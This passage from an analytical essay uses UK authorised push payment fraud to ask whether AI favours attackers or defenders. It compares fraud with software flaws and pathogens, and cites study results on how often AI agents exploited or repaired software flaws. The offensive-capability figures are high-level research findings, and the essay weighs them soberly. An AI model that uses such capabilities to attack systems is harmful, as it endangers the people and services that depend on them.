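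They say that researchers most need a record of attacks that failed. Without it, nobody can tell whether there is little terrorism because the police are effective or because terrorists are doing something else. APP fraud has the same gap, since UK Finance publishes no figure for attempts. Publishing such a record is risky because each terrorist group sees only its own failures and could learn from everyone else's. Scam gangs have much less to learn. One compound approached about 50,000 people in a month, so it already knew a great deal about what failed. Publishing the share of APP fraud that each bank stopped, by type of scam, would reveal less than a record of individual attempts and would still let researchers test most of the claims in this debate.

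### Fraud, software and disease compared

How far these results apply elsewhere depends on five features of an attack. The table compares APP fraud with attacks on software flaws and the deliberate misuse of pathogens.

| | APP fraud | Software flaws | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can defenders fix the weakness for good? | Rarely, because the story changes and there are always new victims | Often, if the patch works and users install it | Partly, since a vaccine may not work against a changed pathogen |
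| Who sees the attack? | The victim sees all of it and believes it, and the bank sees a payment | The system's owner, if it keeps records and reads them | Possibly nobody until people fall ill |
| How soon is failure visible? | Within days for purchase scams, often after a year or more for investment scams | From minutes to years | Within days or weeks, while the disease spreads |
| Who pays? | Victims and banks, but rarely platforms | Users, and often not the software's maker | The whole population |
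| How bad is one success? | About £2,300 on average | From trivial to a failure of vital services | Up to a pandemic |

Software differs most from fraud in the first row, but recent results make the difference look smaller. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could exploit or repair flaws in five software environments whose solutions were not public. Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three, including one where attack averaged 0.60 out of 1 and repair 0.08. The researchers chose software they knew well, so the five cases are not a representative sample.

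On 209 software flaws that were already public, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs. GPT-5.3-Codex, another OpenAI model, succeeded at 161 attacks and 175 repairs, so the better attacker was only slightly better at repairs. Heldt and colleagues also tested whether repairs held. After a defender had stopped the original exploit, a different one still succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or 18%. This resembles a customer who tries again through another bank after a payment is blocked, although a bank may also face the customer's objections, while a programmer can usually keep working on a repair without such resistance.

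Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, says that AI is already superhuman at finding software flaws and writing exploits, that it will probably become similarly good at writing patches, and that it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will win.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop in November. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and the agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Similarly, platforms could stop more paid scam adverts with tools they already have. Like BioCatch's count of scam attempts, a rise in recorded attacks can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such increases may partly reflect better detection.

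Pathogens differ from both because they spread without further effort from the attacker. A single success is therefore far worse, but defenders can end an outbreak by preventing a large enough share of infections. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, preventing 60% of infections leaves each case causing 1.2 more, so the outbreak grows. Preventing 70% leaves 0.9, so it dies out. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which air filters have already reduced transmission so much that it is enough for 60% of people to wear masks and stay at home when necessary. Fraud has no such threshold, because preventing one scam rarely prevents others. The response of fraud losses to better defences is therefore weak evidence of how an epidemic would respond.

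### From fraud to "AI favours offence"

The argument that fraud shows AI favouring attackers needs five steps:

1. Since late 2022, attackers and defenders have both had much better AI.
2. Losses have risen since then, especially in scams where the victim trusts a fraudulent payee.
3. Better AI caused much of that rise.
4. Other attacks resemble scams in the respects that let AI help criminals.
5. AI therefore favours offence in general.

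The first two premises are true of Britain. The third is the weakest, because the types of scam in which AI should help criminals most have not clearly grown faster than the others, and CEO fraud has more than halved since 2022.

A defender of the argument can reply that AI also helps with fake listings, that many recent investment scams have yet to come to light, and that better bank controls may have hidden some of AI's effect. These points are all plausible, and they explain how AI could have increased losses without leaving a clear pattern in the data, but the lack of a pattern is not evidence that it did. The third premise needs more direct evidence, such as a comparison of gangs before and after they bought AI tools.

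One objection to the fourth premise is that programmers can patch software. The reply is that, as they do, attackers will rely more on deceiving people, so fraud may become a better guide to hacking than it is now. Stolen passwords and fake calls to a company's help desk exploit the same human weakness as an APP scam. This makes the argument more relevant to attacks on people, but does not extend it to flaws that an AI finds in code, or to pathogens, which need no victim's consent. Even this narrower argument depends on the third premise.

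### From fraud to "AI favours defence"

The opposite argument starts from the places where losses fell:

1. Criminals adopted generative AI widely.
2. Losses still fell in some countries and types of scam where defenders had strengthened their controls.
3. The controls caused those falls, and criminals did not simply take the money elsewhere.
4. AI gave the controls their advantage.
5. Other fields allow similar controls.
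6. AI therefore favours defence in general.

Insiders' accounts support the first premise. Australian losses and British redirection scams support the second. The evidence only partly supports the third, because some British losses may have moved to international payments, and gangs that targeted Australians may have turned to victims elsewhere.

The fourth premise has the largest gap, because name checks, call blocking and refund liability need little AI. Someone could reply that banks score payments with machine learning, which is also AI, and that refund liability worked partly by making some firms build new models.

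That reply credits AI with some of the defence but doesn't show how much. Lohn (2025) argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that the useful question is how AI shifts the balance, regardless of which side already has the advantage. He reviews eighteen arguments about cyber conflict, nine for each side, and finds no single answer for hacking as a whole. To measure the shift in fraud, researchers would have to compare banks that adopted AI controls with similar banks that adopted only simpler controls.

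The fifth premise fails for pathogens because biology can tolerate far less failure than payments can. Payment firms can refund much of the fraud they fail to stop. Suppose defenders stopped 99% of 1,000 attempts in each field. The ten successful APP scams would cost about £23,000 in total, which two banks could refund within a week. Ten successful releases of a dangerous pathogen could kill a very large number of people, and those deaths could not be reversed. Defences that work well enough for payments could therefore be far too weak for biology, even if AI had improved defences in both fields by the same amount.
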